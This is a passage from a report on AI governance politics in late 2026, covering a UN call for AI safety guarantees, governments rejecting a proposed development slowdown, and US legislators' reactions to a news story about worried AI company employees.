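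By the autumn of 2026, the agreement at Bletchley looked weak. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, urged countries in September to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place "before it is too late", according to Fortune (2026). Trump and China both rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed that month. Each government can believe the risk is real and still refuse to act first, which is the same problem that the employees described in July.

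American legislators are divided too. After the Axios story in November, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted the worried employees to speak to the public directly, IBTimes UK reports. Both are Democrats, and Casar had sponsored a bill to pause AI development before the story appeared.
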